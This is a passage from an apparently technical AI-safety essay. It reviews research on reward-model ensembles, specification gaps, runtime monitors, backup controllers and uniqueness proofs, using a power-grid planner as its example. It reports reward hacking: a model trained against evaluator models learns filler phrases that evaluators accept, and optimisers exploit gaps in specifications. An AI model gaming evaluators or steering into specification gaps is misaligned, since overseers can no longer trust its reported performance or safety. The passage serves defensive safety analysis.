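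Two studies from 2023 tested this on the small models of the time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues got the more favourable result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, and used the models' scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Picking by the average score led to reward hacking, but picking by the lowest score, which resembles requiring every specification to permit a plan, did not.

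When Coste and colleagues trained the language model against the ensemble instead, using the lowest score reduced the problem, but to eliminate it they also had to add a small penalty for diverging from the original model. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement throughout, so they could not have detected any mistake it shared with the five smaller ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked at what the trained models wrote. They built more varied ensembles by training five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turning each into a reward model. On a summarising task, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those chosen by a single reward model. They judged the answers with a larger reward model trained on the same data.

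But all five reward models had some of the same weaknesses. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's training data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the assistant wrote lists about half the time. In one summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. In another, where the reward models scored factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

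Eisenstein and colleagues also found that a reward model's average accuracy doesn't show how it will behave under search. Their 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models built on different language models scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion with newer models. A small language model was trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded when an evaluator model judged its answer correct. When the model served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write filler such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

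The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different developers: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Training was smoother but ended in the same collapse, because the model found filler that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving the evaluator the true answer to 1% of the problems worked better than adding three evaluators and largely prevented the collapse.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how search and shared errors combine. Suppose J judges each have errors of variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of their average error is

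**v = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).**

If large scoring errors are rare enough and a search picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the judges' average score will overstate the chosen answer's quality by at most about √(2v log K), plus any constant bias, where v is the variance of the average score's error. Going from 10 answers to 10,000 doubles this bound, so search exploits a smooth scoring error much more slowly than it finds a gap in a yes-or-no rule. But adding judges can't reduce v below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each judge's error and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, its result converges to what optimising the biased average would produce.

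Afrin and Shihab tested real models and found that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones. The judges may be somewhat more independent than this, because the study measured errors against another AI model, and it shows that noise in such a reference looks like an error that all the judges share.

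They also had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score across the five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Ranking answers by the lowest score any judge gave them was not reliably better than ranking them by the average. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so these percentages would not carry over to a stronger one.

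### How a written specification differs

These results don't transfer directly to the grid, because a specification can be fully met, whereas a reward model keeps giving higher scores for more of whatever it responds to. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to be bounded partly for this reason, so that a system can satisfy one completely and be under less pressure to optimise. But the grid's planner still minimises cost among the plans that pass, and the cheapest plan is likely to be at the limit of what the formulas permit.

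People can read a formal specification, and a solver can compare it with another team's. Neither is possible with a reward model, which may score unfamiliar answers in ways nobody anticipated. Separate human teams should also vary more than five reward models that differ only in their random seeds. On these points, specifications from separate teams are probably safer than an ensemble of reward models.

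Written specifications still fail under search. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements, most of them problems for AI systems to prove or disprove. Experts in both the mathematics and the formal language review each new statement. AI provers regularly attempt the whole collection, and when people inspect the results, they mainly find statements that don't match what the mathematicians meant. The project has fixed 291 such errors, although reviewers and users found some without the provers.

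A search for anything provable tends to turn up misstated problems, even though the provers aren't looking for them, because a misstated problem is likely to be easier to solve than the real one (*OEIS Open*, 2026). A search for anything cheap could likewise turn up mistakes in the grid's specifications. But this doesn't always happen. *OEIS Open* also cites an AI system that resolved 44 conjectures about number sequences, and a human review found that none had been misstated.

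*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar example from software. Researchers tested IronFleet, a formally verified system for coordinating many computers. Its specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once, although the program ensured this. When the researchers disabled the code that filtered out repeated requests, the program still passed verification.

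### Protections that might not share the gap

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI suggest several protections besides the specifications, but some of these use the same world model and could share its errors.

A project can write conservative specifications, which forbid more than they need to so that small mistakes don't matter. The short rule suggested earlier, that no line may be overloaded for more than fifteen minutes in any hour, would block the schedule with the dip at 12:15. But by itself it would let the planner overload every line for fifteen minutes of every hour, even when there is no fault, so the project should add it to the other formulas instead of replacing them with it.

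Like the other formulas, the short rule uses the world model's line ratings. If those are too high for a hot, still afternoon, a planner that runs lines up to the limit will overheat them more often than a cautious program would. Lowering every rating by 10% would protect against errors of up to about that size, but it would waste capacity on cool days and would not protect against hazards that the world model leaves out.

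Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system at runtime for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup controller if they appear. The backup is needed because a self-driving car at speed or a power grid can't simply turn its controller off. In one design, the verifier checks a couple of steps ahead, and the backup takes over if the planner's next move could put the grid in a state the backup couldn't recover from.

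A monitor of this kind can catch errors in the world model but not errors in the specification. The schedule with the dip at 12:15 would go as the world model predicts, so the alarm would not go off. The monitor also repeats any error in a line's rating if it compares the line's load with that rating, but not if it measures the metal's temperature. The temperature limit still has to be right, but it can come from tests on the metal instead of the dispatch system's model.

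The backup, the operators' old dispatch program, may have worked well for years, but only in situations that it and the weather produced. A planner could load the grid in a pattern that the old program has never had to recover from. The proof that recovery is possible relies on the world model, so the proof could be wrong in those unfamiliar states.

The project can approve the AI system for short periods, such as an hour, rather than indefinitely, and shut it down or switch to a safe mode if the next approval fails. The proof is easier because it covers fewer steps, and errors in the world model have less time to accumulate.

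But if the verifier uses the same specifications every hour, it will approve the same gap every hour. With scattered omissions, a planner that considers 1,000 new plans an hour has a 71% chance of finding a gap plan in the first hour and a 92% chance by the end of the second. A short limit can even create a gap, because the cheapest plan for one hour may leave the lines hot at the start of the next. Requiring each plan to end in a state from which the backup can recover would help. A short limit mainly helps by giving people a chance to stop the system, but only if someone checks what happened during the hour.

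Some proponents would require the AI system to prove both that its solution meets the specification and that no other solution does. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it couldn't choose a harmful option from several permitted ones or hide a message in its choice. Where this is impractical, they suggest limiting how much choice the system has.

Requiring a proof that only one plan meets the specification is a strong defence against an AI system with aims of its own, but it doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Most safety rules permit many plans, so the grid project would have to add a requirement that singles one out. The obvious choice is the cheapest plan that satisfies all three formulas. If that is a gap plan, the proof of uniqueness guarantees that the system will choose it or do nothing.

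Unique solutions are also uncommon even where they might be expected. Silva and colleagues examined the specifications of 3,910 small verified programs and certified that 3,323 of them, or 85%, allowed more than one output for the same input. One program was supposed to count the rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Many of the specifications came from AI-generated benchmarks, and those written by engineers might be stricter. Allowing several outputs may be a mistake in a specification of what a program should compute, but a safety rule is meant to leave some choice.

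### Running the search before deployment

Because search is likely to find gaps in the specifications, it is dangerous in deployment but useful for testing. Before deployment, the project can run the planner in the world model, collect the cheapest plans that pass all three specifications, and show them to the operators. If the omissions are scattered, 10,000 plans would almost certainly include one that exploits a gap, and sorting them by cost should bring it near the top. *Formal Conjectures* already uses AI provers in this way to improve its statements.

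People still have to recognise the gap. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, three wrong statements survived several rounds of review by the AI system trying to prove them. Only a person who constructed counterexamples noticed the errors. The grid operators should therefore judge the plans themselves.

The operators should keep checking plans for gaps after deployment. Suppose the system makes a plan every five minutes, one in ten exploits a gap, and the operators review a random 1% of all plans. They would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one plan that exploits a gap within ten days. These reviews help against gaps that slowly wear out the power lines, but not against one that causes a blackout the first time it is exploited. A more capable planner might also find gaps that the earlier search missed, so the project should repeat the search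 whenever it upgrades the planner.

### What survives for each kind of system

An ordinary controller here is one that responds to situations as they arise, without searching widely for better plans. A strong optimiser searches well enough to find almost any gap it can reach.

| Claim for author redundancy | Ordinary controller | Strong optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Proving against an extra specification lets in no new unsafe history | Holds | Holds |
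| Comparing drafts exposes some errors | Holds | Holds |
| A gap in 0.125% of situations causes trouble about that often | Roughly holds, if the estimate covers the situations that really arise | Fails |
| Trouble from a gap is no likelier than the existence of a gap | Holds, but is usually much too cautious | Holds, and may be close to the true risk |

The last two rows change how a safety case should use its numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agreed specification contains a gap, the gap would affect one storm in a hundred, and the grid has ten storms a year. With an ordinary controller, the chance that the gap causes trouble in a given year is about 0.5%. With a strong optimiser that can steer into the gap, it could be close to 5%. A safety case for a strong optimiser should therefore assume that the optimiser will find any gap it can reach, and claim credit for author redundancy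 only to the extent that redundancy makes a gap less likely to exist.
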